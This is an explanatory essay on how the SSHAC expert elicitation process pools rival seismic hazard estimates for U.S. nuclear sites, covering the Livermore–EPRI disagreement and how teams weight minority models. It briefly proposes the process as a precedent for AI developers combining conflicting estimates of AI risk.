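# Seismic hazard expert elicitation for nuclear sites as a precedent for pooling rival AI risk estimates

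## What does it mean to estimate a hazard when experts disagree?

Expert elicitation is the formal collection of specialists' judgements, usually as probabilities, on a question that data alone cannot settle. It has played a large part in estimating earthquake hazard at U.S. nuclear sites since the 1980s, and has had a set procedure, the SSHAC process, since 1997. The process is named after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, seven specialists who wrote the original guidance for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (which licenses reactors), the Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute. The process combines earth scientists' competing models into one probability distribution that a regulator can use.

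Before building a nuclear plant, the site's owner has to decide how much shaking it should withstand, and a mistake is hard to correct afterward. The earthquakes that could wreck the plant are too rare to count at the site, and qualified earth scientists who look at the same evidence give different probabilities for them.

In their committee report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (1997), Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues attribute the disagreement to thin evidence. Even in coastal California, where earthquakes are fairly frequent, scientists have limited data on where the faults lie and how fast they slip, and each new large earthquake brings major insights. Along much of the eastern seaboard and in the Great Plains, scientists do not understand well what causes earthquakes. The committee therefore treated the differences between experts as legitimate. In the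 U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018), the agency's staff and contractors still called a significant level of expert judgement unavoidable.

### From earthquakes to a hazard curve

It is hard to avoid probabilities by designing for the worst possible earthquake, as Baker (2015) shows in *Introduction to Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*. Suppose a site has a small fault close by and a larger one further off. The small fault may produce the strongest rapid vibration and the large one the strongest slow swaying, so neither earthquake is the worst for every structure. The shaking from a single earthquake also varies a great deal from place to place. In the 1999 Chi-Chi earthquake in Taiwan, instruments between 1 and 3 km from the rupture gave values from 0.15 g to more than 1 g for a structure that sways about once a second,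 where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Someone can also plausibly propose a larger event than any the designer picks.

Probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA) estimates how often shaking at a site is likely to exceed each given strength, rather than assuming the worst case. The engineer C. Allin Cornell, later a member of the committee, formalized it in 1968. *Consistency of seismic hazard estimates from a physics-based earthquake simulator* (Gómez-Novell, Visini and colleagues, 2025) still calls it the standard framework. Field's introduction for beginners, *Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis (PSHA)*, divides it into three steps.

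The first step is to list the earthquakes that could affect the site, with a magnitude, a location and a yearly rate for each. Some come from known faults. Where nobody can identify the faults, analysts draw an area on the map and assume that earthquakes are equally likely anywhere inside it. Small earthquakes greatly outnumber large ones, usually in line with the Gutenberg–Richter law:

log₁₀ λₘ = a − bm

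Here λₘ is the yearly rate of earthquakes larger than magnitude m, a reflects how active the region is, and b is typically about 1. With b equal to 1, each whole step up in magnitude makes earthquakes ten times rarer. Historical records are often too short to fix the rates of the largest events, so analysts add geological traces of prehistoric ones, as the U.S. Geological Survey does for the national maps that it describes in USGS's *What is earthquake hazard?*

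The second step is a ground-motion model, a formula for how strongly an earthquake of a given size shakes the ground at a given distance. Modern models have dozens of coefficients. For teaching, Baker uses an obsolete one from 1979 that fits on a line:

ln A = −0.152 + 0.859M − 1.803 ln(R + 25)

A is the typical peak acceleration in g, M the magnitude and R the distance in kilometres. Recordings scatter widely around the typical value, so the model also includes a standard deviation, here 0.57 in ln A. For a magnitude 6.5 earthquake, the chance of exceeding 1 g is 16% at a distance of 3 km, 4.3% at 10 km and 0.08% at 30 km.

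The third step combines the other two. For every possible earthquake, the analyst multiplies its yearly rate by the chance that it would shake the site more strongly than a chosen level, and adds up the results. In one of Baker's examples, a single source 10 km from the site produces an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more once every fifty years on average, with an upper limit of magnitude 8. The table shows three of the twelve magnitude bands in the sum, each a quarter of a unit wide.

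| Band starts at magnitude | Share of the source's earthquakes | Chance of exceeding 0.2 g | Chance of exceeding 1 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 43.8% | 12.4% | close to 0 |
| 6.0 | 4.4% | 63.8% | 0.7% |
| 7.0 | 0.4% | 96.9% | 16.8% |

Over all twelve bands, about 27% of the earthquakes produce shaking above 0.2 g and about 0.48% produce shaking above 1 g. Multiplying these shares by the source's rate of 0.02 earthquakes a year gives annual frequencies of exceedance of 0.0054 for 0.2 g and 0.000096 for 1 g. Repeating the calculation for many strengths of shaking and joining the points gives the hazard curve, a graph of shaking strength against annual frequency of exceedance.

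The curve's height at 1 g on the horizontal axis shows the frequency of exceeding 1 g, which is 0.000096 a year, or slightly less than 1 in 10,000. Engineers also quote the inverse, the return period, which here is about 10,400 years. This is the average time between exceedances, which don't occur on a regular schedule. At frequencies this low, the annual frequency almost equals the probability of an exceedance in any one year, and Budnitz and colleagues use the two terms interchangeably.

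In Baker's example, earthquakes of magnitude 6.5 and above are about 3% of the total but account for more than three quarters of the expected exceedances of 1 g. The hazard estimate therefore depends heavily on the events with the shortest record.

### Why waiting cannot settle the matter

In principle, one could estimate the hazard by observing the site instead of modelling it. PSHA analysts usually assume that earthquakes follow a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at a steady average rate. The probability of at least one exceedance in t years is then 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the annual frequency of exceedance.

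If the annual frequency of exceedance is 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no exceedance in fifty years is 99.5%. If the frequency is 1 in 1,000, the chance is still 95%. Fifty years without an exceedance are almost equally likely under both estimates, so they do very little to show which is right. At the lower frequency, an observer would have to wait about 30,000 years for a 95% chance of seeing even one.

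Measuring how often an event happens takes much longer than recording a single event. Beauval, Bard and colleagues (2008), in *Can Strong-Motion Observations be Used to Constrain Probabilistic Seismic-Hazard Estimates?*, used the properties of Poisson processes to compute the shortest record that gives a reliable rate at one site. The relative error of a counted rate is roughly one over the square root of the number of events, so an error of 20% requires about 25 events. At a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, 25 events take about 250,000 years. Instrument networks are far younger than that. Rey, Beauval and Douglas (2018), in *Do French macroseismic intensity observations agree with expectations*, note that the first one in mainland France dates from the mid-1990s.

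Scientists can still check parts of the calculation by counting small earthquakes and comparing a ground-motion model with recordings from other places. But these checks are weakest for large earthquakes at short distances. Field plots one well-known model against southern Californian data and finds a single recording within 10 km of an earthquake of about magnitude 7.5. Published models often differ significantly in this range, and the hazard in seismically active regions is often most sensitive to it.

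### Chance and ignorance

PSHA separates two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory variability is the randomness that is irreducible within a given model. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, including about which model is right, and more research can in principle reduce it.

Field illustrates both with one stretch of fault 10 km from a site. Suppose first that the fault produces a magnitude 6.0 earthquake every 22 years on average and a magnitude 7.8 earthquake every 300 years. Nobody knows which will come next, but given enough time both will. This is aleatory variability, and the analyst adds the two contributions to get one hazard curve.

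Now suppose that the fault produces only one size of earthquake, and scientists cannot yet tell whether its magnitude is 6.0 or 7.8. This uncertainty is epistemic. Adding the two contributions would be a mistake, since only one of the earthquakes actually occurs. The analyst instead draws a separate hazard curve for each magnitude, knowing that only one can be right. With Field's inputs, the annual frequency of exceeding 1 g is about 3 in 10,000 if the fault produces the larger earthquake and about 3 in 100,000 if it produces the smaller one. Further study of the fault could close this tenfold gap.

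Budnitz and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a thought experiment. If analysts had thousands of years of earthquake records and of recordings at the site, their epistemic uncertainty would fall almost to zero, but they still could not forecast the strongest shaking of the coming year.

The committee nonetheless called the division "somewhat arbitrary", because it depends on the model. A formula that uses only magnitude and distance will always leave scatter, however much data scientists collect. If they add a variable, such as the stress that a fault releases when it slips, they may explain part of the scatter, and what counted as chance in the old model becomes something they can learn about. Some probability theorists go further and hold that all uncertainty is lack of knowledge.

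The engineer Daniele Veneziano argued in 1994 that the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is ambiguous for geological hazards and that only the total uncertainty matters to a decision. The committee conceded much of this. It offered no general rule for sorting uncertainties into the two classes, and it accepted that the split makes little difference to someone who needs only the average annual hazard. It still defended the distinction, partly with a 1937 theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti about repeated trials whose order does not affect their probability, such as coin tosses. Anyone who sees the trials that way can treat them as independent events with one fixed but unknown chance of success, and put a separate probability distribution on that chance. The scatter of the trials is then aleatory, and the distribution is epistemic. The committee's practical defence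 was that drawing the distinction makes analysts ask whether their assumptions hold and what the alternatives are. A large epistemic uncertainty, unlike a large aleatory one, can also be a reason to put off a decision and do more research.

Experts may also interpret the same question differently. In a study of the Peach Bottom 2 reactor in Pennsylvania, analysts asked a group of experts at what internal pressure the containment building would fail. The experts gave probabilities for five candidate pressures but debated what those probabilities meant. They could express uncertainty about a single fixed failure pressure, or variation in the failure pressure from one occasion to the next. The experts judged this variation small and dropped it. Had they kept it, the right question would have been how often the building would fail at each pressure, and how sure they were of that frequency. Each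 expert had understood the original question somewhat differently. When this happens, experts can give different probabilities without disagreeing about how the building would behave.

### The logic tree

Analysts usually represent epistemic uncertainty with a logic tree, a branching diagram of possible assumptions. The first fork might be a choice between two maps of the local faults, the second a choice among three values for the largest earthquake a fault can produce, and the last a choice among four ground-motion models. That makes 24 paths through the tree. Each path is a complete set of assumptions and yields its own hazard curve. Analysts also give each branch a weight, a number for how strongly they believe in it.

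The outcome is a family of curves, which analysts summarize by levels of confidence. For example, they may be 85% confident that the true curve lies below a certain line. They can also average the curves into one, but Field warns that an average alone misleads when the curves are far apart. Two studies could have the same average even though the experts nearly agreed in one and disagreed widely in the other.

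### A comparable choice for AI developers

Developers of advanced AI systems face a similar choice. A company that publishes a very capable system for anyone to copy cannot recall it, and there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency. Developers' estimates of the danger conflict, and any developer can go ahead on its own estimate. Unlike seismologists, who have the Gutenberg–Richter law, they have no agreed way to relate the frequency of disasters to the frequency of small mishaps. Three features of the seismic process might still help them. First, a study has to represent the full range of views that survive technical challenge, instead of choosing one. Second, an independent panel follows the work throughout and closes it with a letter to the organisation that paid for it, because, as the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission stresses, no quantitative test can prove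 that the study has represented that range. Third, the analysts must document their weights and the reasons for them in enough detail for an outside reviewer to reproduce the calculation.

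## Why did two expert studies of the same nuclear sites disagree?

The SSHAC process grew out of a disagreement over nuclear plants east of the Rocky Mountains. A major earthquake had struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886, and by 1982 the U.S. Geological Survey thought another might strike there or elsewhere along the eastern seaboard. It wrote to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to suggest new hazard estimates for the region. Sobel's *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (1994) describes the two studies that followed. The NRC paid Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a federal research centre in California, to study every plant then operating in the region. It also urged the nuclear industry to do an independent study, partly to have figures to compare with Livermore's. A consortium of utilities, the Seismicity Owners Group,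 paid the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research body, to do this.

### How each study questioned its experts

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory published its estimates for 69 sites in 1989. It had recruited 11 experts on where and how often earthquakes occur, and 5 on ground motion. NRC's *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (2012) describes the method. Each expert told the laboratory which data would be useful, received them, and filled in a written questionnaire. The team leaders helped by letter, telephone and individual meetings, and asked about unclear answers. They held no workshops, did not encourage the experts to discuss their answers with one another, and kept the experts' names off the published answers.

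Livermore then paired every seismicity expert with every ground-motion expert and calculated a distribution of hazard for each of the 55 pairs. It used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeats the calculation many times with values drawn at random from the ranges the experts gave. Budnitz and colleagues point out that this kind of sampling implicitly gives every expert the same weight.

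EPRI covered 56 of the same sites. It grouped its earth scientists into six teams, each with a seismologist, a geologist and a geophysicist, and gave every team the same database. The teams met in workshops to identify data and competing hypotheses, and the project staff then interviewed each team separately. EPRI's own analysts, rather than a panel of experts, developed and weighted several ground-motion models and combined them with the teams' interpretations through a logic tree.

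Both studies gave the experts only limited feedback on how their answers affected the hazard estimates. The organisers knew that their methods differed, but there was no guidance on procedure, and they had little reason to expect the differences to matter much.

### How far apart the results were

A panel of the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body separate from the NRC, compared the results in its 1997 review of the SSHAC committee's report. The two studies ranked the sites in roughly the same order of hazard, but Livermore's mean estimates were consistently higher than EPRI's, and the panel described the gap as "orders of magnitude".

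The median hazard curves, which have half of the probability above them and half below, were much closer than the means. At two of the three sites the panel plotted, Livermore's median was still well above EPRI's, and Livermore's range of uncertainty was much wider. A wide range can raise the mean without moving the median much, because an average of numbers that differ by powers of ten depends mostly on the largest.

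The consultancy Risk Engineering, in *Seismic Hazard Evaluation for the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant, Paducah, Kentucky* (1991), compared the two studies' medians at a uranium enrichment plant. For a site on rock, EPRI's median estimate was that shaking would exceed 0.21 g once in 1,000 years. Livermore's median estimate was that shaking would exceed 0.23 g, a slightly higher level, once in 500 years. At the same level of shaking, the median frequencies therefore differed by a factor of a little more than two.

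The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) had to decide which study to believe when assessing its own nuclear facilities. DOE's seismic working group (1992) concluded that the two were highly similar. Some of the same experts had taken part in both, and the values they supplied generally overlapped. The studies differed mainly in how they assessed uncertainty, and the group questioned how well the experts understood what they were asked to estimate. It advised against using either study's mean curve. As an interim measure, DOE recommended a correction factor based on both studies' results between the 15th and 85th percentiles, and expected later work to show that the hazard was lower than this factor implied.

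### Expert 5

One of Livermore's five ground-motion experts, known as Expert 5, predicted much stronger shaking than the other four. Risk Engineering reported Livermore's median results for Paducah with and without this expert. The table gives each study's estimate of the shaking on rock that would be exceeded at the site once, on average, in the stated period. Velocity at 1 Hz measures slow shaking, in centimetres per second.

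| Measure and return period | EPRI | Livermore, four experts | Livermore, all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak acceleration, 500 years | 0.15 g | 0.18 g | 0.23 g |
| Peak acceleration, 1,000 years | 0.21 g | 0.25 g | 0.31 g |
| Peak acceleration, 5,000 years | 0.40 g | 0.47 g | 0.57 g |
| Velocity at 1 Hz, 500 years | 4.1 | 9.2 | 14.0 |
| Velocity at 1 Hz, 1,000 years | 6.6 | 14.0 | 21.0 |
| Velocity at 1 Hz, 5,000 years | 18.0 | 32.0 | 47.0 |

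At this site, removing Expert 5 closes about half of the gap in velocity and about 60% of the gap in peak acceleration. For slow shaking, the other four experts still gave values around twice EPRI's. Removing Expert 5 probably had a larger effect on the mean, since DOE notes that Expert 5's model could dominate the upper percentiles of Livermore's results, especially on rock.

Two specialists, McCann and McGuire, questioned how Expert 5 had built the model. It was based on earthquake intensity, a scale of felt effects and damage, and used recordings from the western United States to predict shaking in the east. The same DOE working group also thought EPRI might have understated the uncertainty in its ground-motion models. If so, EPRI's range was too narrow, which accounted for some of the gap between the two studies.

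Risk Engineering preferred neither study for Paducah because both treated earthquakes as points. That is a poor approximation near the New Madrid seismic zone, where a fault may rupture over a long distance. Risk Engineering's own analysis allowed for long ruptures and gave peak accelerations of 0.22, 0.31 and 0.62 g for the three periods, close to Livermore's results with Expert 5 included. This is a reason not to assume that the highest estimate must be wrong, though it doesn't show that Expert 5 was right, since Expert 5's high values had a different cause.

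Budnitz and colleagues call the treatment of outliers a primary motivation for their new procedure. They define an outlier as an expert whose interpretation differs greatly from the rest of the panel's and who cannot support it with solid data or reasoning. In one earlier study, an expert was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the damage scale, would occur throughout the northwestern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting gives this view a weight of one fifth. The committee argued that if only one in a hundred specialists would agree with it, a weight of one hundredth represents the scientific community better. The definition is difficult to apply to Expert 5 because someone has to judge whether the expert's reasoning is solid.

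### What changed when Livermore asked again

Livermore questioned its experts again in 1992 and 1993, after finding a flaw in its questions about how often earthquakes occur. The original questionnaire asked for *a* and *b*, the two numbers in the Gutenberg–Richter law, and for the uncertainty in each. NRC reports that the lack of correlation between *a* and *b* was an important reason Livermore's results differed from EPRI's.

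Suppose, for example, that the records for an area show one earthquake above magnitude 4 every ten years. If b is 1, then a must be 3 to match the records, and the law gives one earthquake above magnitude 7 every 10,000 years. If b is 0.9, a must be 2.6, and if b is 1.1, a must be 3.4, so the interval between earthquakes above magnitude 7 ranges from about 5,000 to 20,000 years. But a computer that draws a and b independently may combine an a of 3.4 with a b of 0.9, which gives an earthquake above magnitude 7 about every 800 years. No expert would accept that result, because the same combination gives six times as many earthquakes above magnitude 4 as the records show.

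Before interviewing each expert individually in the second round, Livermore sent them the earthquake rates implied by their old answers, alongside the rates in the historical record. The interviewers explained the problem and asked directly for the number of earthquakes at two magnitudes, with a median and bounds for each. Sobel reports that every expert's uncertainty fell significantly, while their preferred values changed little. The experts generally kept their estimates of the largest possible earthquake, and Livermore did not ask them to redraw their maps.

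Livermore also changed its questions on ground motion. It held one workshop on how to question experts and another on the latest research. It then asked each expert how strong the shaking would be for particular magnitudes and distances, such as 10 km from a magnitude 5 earthquake, and merged the answers into one composite model.

The mean frequency of exceeding 0.2 g fell by a factor of 5 to 30, depending on the site. The new answers on earthquake rates reduced it by a factor of about 5, and the new answers on ground motion by a factor of 1 to 10.

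According to Sobel, Livermore got the same hazard estimates whether it combined the experts' new models into a composite or kept them separate. The improvement must therefore have come mainly from the experts' new answers rather than from the way Livermore merged them, although the NRC, in its guidelines, credits the composite model with largely settling the concern about outliers.

Accounts of the remaining gap differ in emphasis. The National Research Council's panel judged that the means now differed only by "small factors" and considered this satisfactory agreement. The NRC's guidelines stress that Livermore's means were still systematically higher at frequencies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 a year, the range that usually matters most for a plant's seismic risk. Sobel found the largest remaining differences at sites on soil and in areas with few earthquakes.

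The regulator used both studies. EPRI's *Program on Technology Innovation* (2005) notes that the rules for new plants rested on results published in 1989 and 1994 for 29 sites. According to NRC's *Issue 199*, these rules used a median frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, and the studies had differed less in their medians. A later NRC risk assessment ran the mean curves from EPRI's 1989 study and Livermore's 1994 study side by side. PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants* reports that EPRI, DOE and the NRC eventually replaced the old earthquake source models with one they had developed together.

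### Was the cause procedural?

The NRC, DOE and EPRI set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee in early 1993, while Livermore was still revising its results. Robert Budnitz, a consultant, chaired it. The other members were George Apostolakis, a professor at MIT; David Boore, a seismologist at the U.S. Geological Survey; Lloyd Cluff, geosciences manager at the utility Pacific Gas & Electric; Allin Cornell, who had formalized PSHA; and two other consultants, Kevin Coppersmith of Geomatrix and Peter Morris of Applied Decision Analysis.

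The committee had ties to both sides of the dispute. The NRC paid some of the members through contracts with Livermore, EPRI was a sponsor, and leading participants in both studies helped with the report. These ties gave the committee frank accounts of what had gone wrong, but also meant that its members were not independent judges of the dispute.

Some of the sponsors and participants wanted the committee to resolve the differences between the two studies, but it decided to recommend a better method and made no forensic examination of past errors. The report's abstract still gives as the most important conclusion that differences in PSHA results are "due to procedural rather than technical differences". The main text is more careful. It attributes many of the major pitfalls to procedure, mentions a "strong feeling" among specialists that procedure was an important reason for the gap, and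 acknowledges that no completely satisfactory explanation had emerged.

Livermore's second round is the best evidence for the diagnosis. The laboratory asked its experts better questions, and their new answers on earthquake rates alone reduced the mean by a factor of five, although their best estimates had barely changed. The evidence on ground motion is less clear because the experts had heard about new research before they answered. Livermore also revised its computer code between the rounds.

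The committee's own workshops on ground motion provide some further support. After long discussion, the experts still disagreed about which single model to use. But when the organisers asked them to assign weights to all the models, their weights were very similar. The form of the question affected how much the experts appeared to disagree.

Other evidence points to technical causes. In 1987 Livermore investigated the gap and found that the two groups had used different cutoffs for the smallest earthquake to include and different ground-motion models, and that only Livermore had corrected for local soil and rock conditions. The National Research Council's panel objected that this did not explain why competent analysts had chosen such different inputs. The objection is fair for the ground-motion models. But the analysts themselves chose the earthquake cutoff and whether to correct for site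 conditions, so interviewing the experts better would not have changed either choice. Even the problem with a and b is partly mathematical, and a statistician could have corrected it without bringing the experts together.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the abstract's. Badly framed questions can inflate experts' stated uncertainty, and with it the mean hazard, by a large factor. It is less clear how much workshops, teams or a shared database contributed, because EPRI differed from Livermore in all three and nobody tested them separately. The convergence also doesn't show that the lower estimates were correct.

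### What the National Research Council endorsed and doubted

The NRC had asked the National Research Council to review the committee's work as it progressed, so that serious flaws could be caught early. The Council's panel met the committee three times and sent formal comments on an incomplete draft in March 1995. The panel accepted the committee's procedural diagnosis, and its final review described the value of choosing experts wisely and guiding their discussions skilfully as the committee's most important message. It praised the ground-motion workshops and the proposal that a facilitator should lead the experts in the most complex studies. It also agreed that experts should know whether they are arguing for a position or evaluating everyone's.

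The panel was less satisfied with the committee's explanation of how it reached its recommendations. In the National Research Council's *Letter Report of the Panel on Seismic Hazard Evaluation* (1995), the panel asked for specific references to the lessons of earlier studies. The final review found that the committee had not supplied the requested details and had cited no earlier hazard studies except Livermore's and EPRI's. Readers therefore cannot trace each recommendation to a documented failure.

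In the 1995 letter, the panel also worried that the facilitator could become a "super expert" who overrules the others, or could produce an apparent consensus where none existed. It asked the committee to remove the word "consensus" from the report's title, and the committee did. The panel also pointed out that the committee wanted different groups to get comparable results from the same method, yet its draft relied on a strong facilitator without stating what qualifications the role required. The final report addresses part of this criticism by describing the facilitator's job as representing the experts' agreement and diversity, rather than deciding who is right.

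In its final review, the panel also found some of the recommended statistics more sophisticated than the data justified. It suggested that combining experts' views by judgement may be at least as valid as using a formula. Its most basic doubt was about the committee's plan to ask experts what the whole informed scientific community would think, as well as what they thought themselves. The panel was not sure that experts could judge the community's views across the entire range of relevant issues.

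## Which expert views must be represented?

The model in a SSHAC study must represent, in the terms of the SSHAC guidelines, the center, body and range of the technically defensible interpretations. It cannot include every idea that earth scientists hold about the site. An interpretation is one reading of the evidence, such as a map of the local faults or a formula for ground motion. It is technically defensible if it survives challenge from other specialists who know the data.

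### Center, body and range

In its 2012 guidelines, the NRC defines the center, body and range as parts of one probability distribution. The center is the best estimate, which the agency equates with the median. The body is the shape of the distribution around the center, where most of the probability lies. The range is the tails, out to the most extreme credible values.

Suppose two teams estimate the largest earthquake that a fault can produce, and give these weights to five magnitudes:

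| Largest magnitude | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 10% | 30% |
| 6.8 | 20% | 15% |
| 7.0 | 40% | 10% |
| 7.2 | 20% | 15% |
| 7.5 | 10% | 30% |

Both distributions have a center of 7.0 and a range from 6.5 to 7.5, but their bodies differ. Team A puts 80% of the weight within 0.2 of the center. Team B puts 60% on the two extremes, perhaps because it thinks the fault breaks either in short segments or along its whole length. Anyone who saw only the best estimate and the limits would miss this difference.

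The distribution expresses epistemic uncertainty, not the variation in shaking from one earthquake to the next. A study needs such a distribution for every component of the hazard model, including source boundaries, earthquake rates and ground-motion formulas. The NRC adds that the team must capture the correlations between components, which Livermore failed to do for *a* and *b* in its first round.

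The NRC regards the hazard as a fact of nature that is knowable in theory. It assumes that experts can find a reasonable range for it by weighing the defensible interpretations. But if all the interpretations that are defensible at a given time share a mistake, the true hazard may lie outside the range, even if the team drew up the range correctly.

### From the community's views to defensible views

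Budnitz and colleagues set the original target in 1997. They wanted each study to represent the interpretations that the "informed technical community" would have if its members did the study themselves. They argued that public policy should rest on the judgement of the whole field, not just of one expert or the few who happened to sit on a panel. The community was hypothetical, and "informed" meant that all its members had seen the project's data and taken part in its discussions.

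According to the NRC, people often ignored the word "informed" or took it to mean simply "expert". Some concluded that a study was a kind of opinion poll. The committee had encouraged this reading by describing an expert panel as a sample of the community and the analyst in charge of a smaller study as its "pollster".

The NRC gives two reasons why a poll would be inadequate. Respondents may not have studied the project's data or taken part in its structured discussions. A poll also collects opinions, whereas a study needs judgements, by which the agency means claims backed by reasoning from the evidence.

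In 2012 the agency therefore changed the target to the center, body and range of the technically defensible interpretations. It also changed the committee's name for the final product from "community distribution" to "integrated distribution". The 2018 guidelines keep the new target. Teams still have to consider the wider community's views, but they no longer have to guess what that community would think if it had attended their workshops. This also addresses the National Research Council panel's doubt that experts could make such a guess.

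The NRC presented the change as consistent with the committee's intent. This is partly true, because Budnitz and colleagues had also asked for the legitimate range of "technically supportable interpretations". But the two targets can produce different results. Under the original target, the expert who was certain of intensity XII earthquakes could keep a weight of one hundredth. Under the later guidelines, a team that finds this view indefensible must leave it out. Conversely, a view that one specialist in a hundred holds may deserve much more than a hundredth of the weight if the evidence for it is good.

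### Two ways to get the range wrong

In its 2018 guidelines, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission tells teams not to add models they don't believe in, with very low weights, just to look inclusive. It objects that this corrupts the purpose of evaluating the models, makes the calculation needlessly complex, and may affect the hazard estimate in unforeseen ways.

In the earlier example of a logic tree with three forks, adding one branch at each fork would raise the number of paths from 24 to 60. The team should give a low weight only to a model it finds defensible but less well supported than its rivals, not to one it has rejected but keeps to avoid an argument with its author.

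The opposite error is a range that is too narrow. The agency attributes it partly to overconfidence and partly to anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to an initial number when new information arrives. It also warns that experts may consider only published models, which may not cover all credible possibilities.

For example, suppose that three published formulas predict 0.20, 0.22 and 0.25 g for a large earthquake close to the site. If their developers all relied on the same few recordings, the formulas may agree closely and still share the same error. In that case, the range from 0.20 to 0.25 g reflects how much the developers' methods differ, but gives little indication of how far the true value might lie from all three.

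A team can avoid this by going beyond the published models. According to the NRC, the ground-motion specialists in a study for the Canadian utility BC Hydro judged the existing formulas inadequate for subduction earthquakes, which occur where one tectonic plate slides beneath another. They developed a new formula, estimated the uncertainty around it, and used that estimate to create the branches of the logic tree.

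The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission claims that the most effective remedy for such biases is to make experts aware of them and encourage them to resist. It does not name the studies behind this claim, and it concedes that its account of the psychology is deliberately simplified and unlikely to be up to date. More concretely, it advises the team's leader to press experts on the limits of their ranges and ask for the assumptions behind each estimate. It also advises the team not to write up its preliminary model in detail, because people who have put a lot of work into a draft are reluctant to change it.

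### Leaving a model out

A team has to consider far more models than it includes. It first gathers all the data, models and methods that could be relevant to the hazard, and it invites experts to argue for competing models at a workshop. The agency wants these experts to include people who developed controversial models. The team then removes the interpretations it does not find credible.

The elicitation team may exclude a model proposed in the technical community only if it documents a technical reason. It must also give reasons for the weights on the models it keeps, and the review panel checks both sets of reasons. The rule on exclusions cannot protect a model that neither the team nor the panel has heard of, because nobody will write down a reason for leaving it out.

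Being unfamiliar with a model is a poor reason to exclude it. The agency warns that experts favour models they know well, models by people they know, and their own. A team might also reject a model because the team dislikes the hazard estimate it produces. This temptation is strongest when the sponsor has already chosen a reactor design that is approved only up to a certain level of shaking. In that case, the agency says, the experts should not see the numerical hazard results while they are still building the model.

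The experts still need to know which assumptions matter, so for early calculations the agency suggests dividing all the ground motions by the value from a reference case. The experts can then see, for example, that one assumption gives shaking 40% stronger than another, without learning whether either result exceeds the reactor's design limit.

The NRC also requires every member of the technical integration team, which builds the model, to be willing to defend the whole distribution by the end of a study. A geologist who prefers one fault map must be able to explain why the others are also defensible. If a member cannot do this, the team must keep discussing.

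### No test of capture

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission says that no quantitative test can prove that a team has represented the center, body and range properly. It argues that if such a test existed, nobody would need a SSHAC study. Confidence has to come from how faithfully the team followed the process and from the review panel's endorsement.

One objection is that the claim is unfalsifiable, because the team decides which interpretations are defensible, the panel agrees, and no measurement can contradict them. Both groups also come from the same small field, so they may mistake their consensus for the full range of possibilities.

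The field is small, as the history of the 2018 guidelines shows. The agency interviewed 27 people, many of whom had worked on SSHAC studies. Two of them, Julian Bommer of Imperial College London and Clifford Munson of the agency's own staff, were also among the six people who wrote the guidelines. Another of the six, Kevin Coppersmith, had been a member of the original committee.

Bommer, Coppersmith and their colleagues have a good answer to anyone who demands proof, since their purpose is to estimate something that nobody can yet verify, but a badly run study could use the same defence. Their point about documentation is more useful, because a regulator can check the panel's main conclusions if the team records its reasons. The claim to have captured the defensible interpretations can then fail, for example if a reader finds a well-supported interpretation that was available at the time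 and that the team overlooked or rejected for a bad reason. The agency treats each study as a snapshot, so later evidence may require an update without showing that the original team did poor work.

Repeating a study would be another check. Budnitz and colleagues wanted independent groups to get comparable results, meaning results that overlap within their broad bands of uncertainty. The NRC went further in 2012 and expected any suitable group of experts to produce the same outcome. Two teams could test this by working separately on the same site with the same data. If their results did not overlap, at least one team would have failed to capture the range of views. Overlap would be weaker evidence that both teams had captured it, because wide bands overlap easily and two teams from one field may overlook the same things.

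It is hard to tell whether a consensus hides real disagreement. In a trial of the elicitation process, completed in 2002, experts studied the region around two nuclear plants in the southeastern United States, Vogtle and Watts Bar. They started with fairly different maps of the earthquake sources and finished with one integrated map. The NRC reports that thorough discussion and the facilitator's guidance narrowed their differences without coercion. Part of the aim was to merge maps that only appeared to differ. But experts may also converge because they defer to a confident colleague or anchor on the first map they see, and the final map would not show why they agreed.

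Budnitz and colleagues knew that a panel could reach an artificial consensus. They asked experts to agree only that one distribution represented the whole informed community, not to agree on a single model or even hold the same probabilities. Experts could do this without changing their scientific opinions, and the committee thought it potentially the easiest kind of consensus to reach. That ease also makes the consensus weak evidence that the distribution is wide enough, since experts can accept a broad compromise without looking hard for what it omits.

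Recording the experts' answers before and after discussion would make it easier to tell persuasion from conformity, especially if they also explained each change. The committee did part of this at its second ground-motion workshop, where it collected the experts' results before, during and after the meeting.

### A minority model with a large effect

A team may face a physically plausible model that has little data and few supporters but would greatly raise the hazard estimate. Budnitz and colleagues describe a similar situation in an imagined study of a bridge in southeastern Illinois. In their example, a geologist argues from traces of prehistoric earthquakes that large ones strike the Wabash Valley every 250 to 500 years on average. The committee would have the analyst ask how the geologist identified the earthquakes, what shows that they were large, how uncertain their dates are, and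 what other specialists think.

Now suppose that a similar claim arises at a nuclear site. The established models all give a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year for exceeding some damaging level of shaking. One geologist thinks that a buried fault ruptures every 500 years, with an even chance of exceeding that level each time. This makes the frequency 1 in 1,000 a year. The geologist can explain why the fault should still be active, but has evidence from only one trench. The mean frequency depends heavily on the weight that the team gives this model:

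| Weight on the minority model | Mean annual frequency | Increase over the established models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100,000 | none |
| 1% | about 1 in 50,000 | 2 times |
| 5% | about 1 in 17,000 | 6 times |
| 20% | about 1 in 4,800 | 21 times |

The median is 1 in 100,000 in every row. The mean passes 1 in 10,000 when the weight reaches about 9%.

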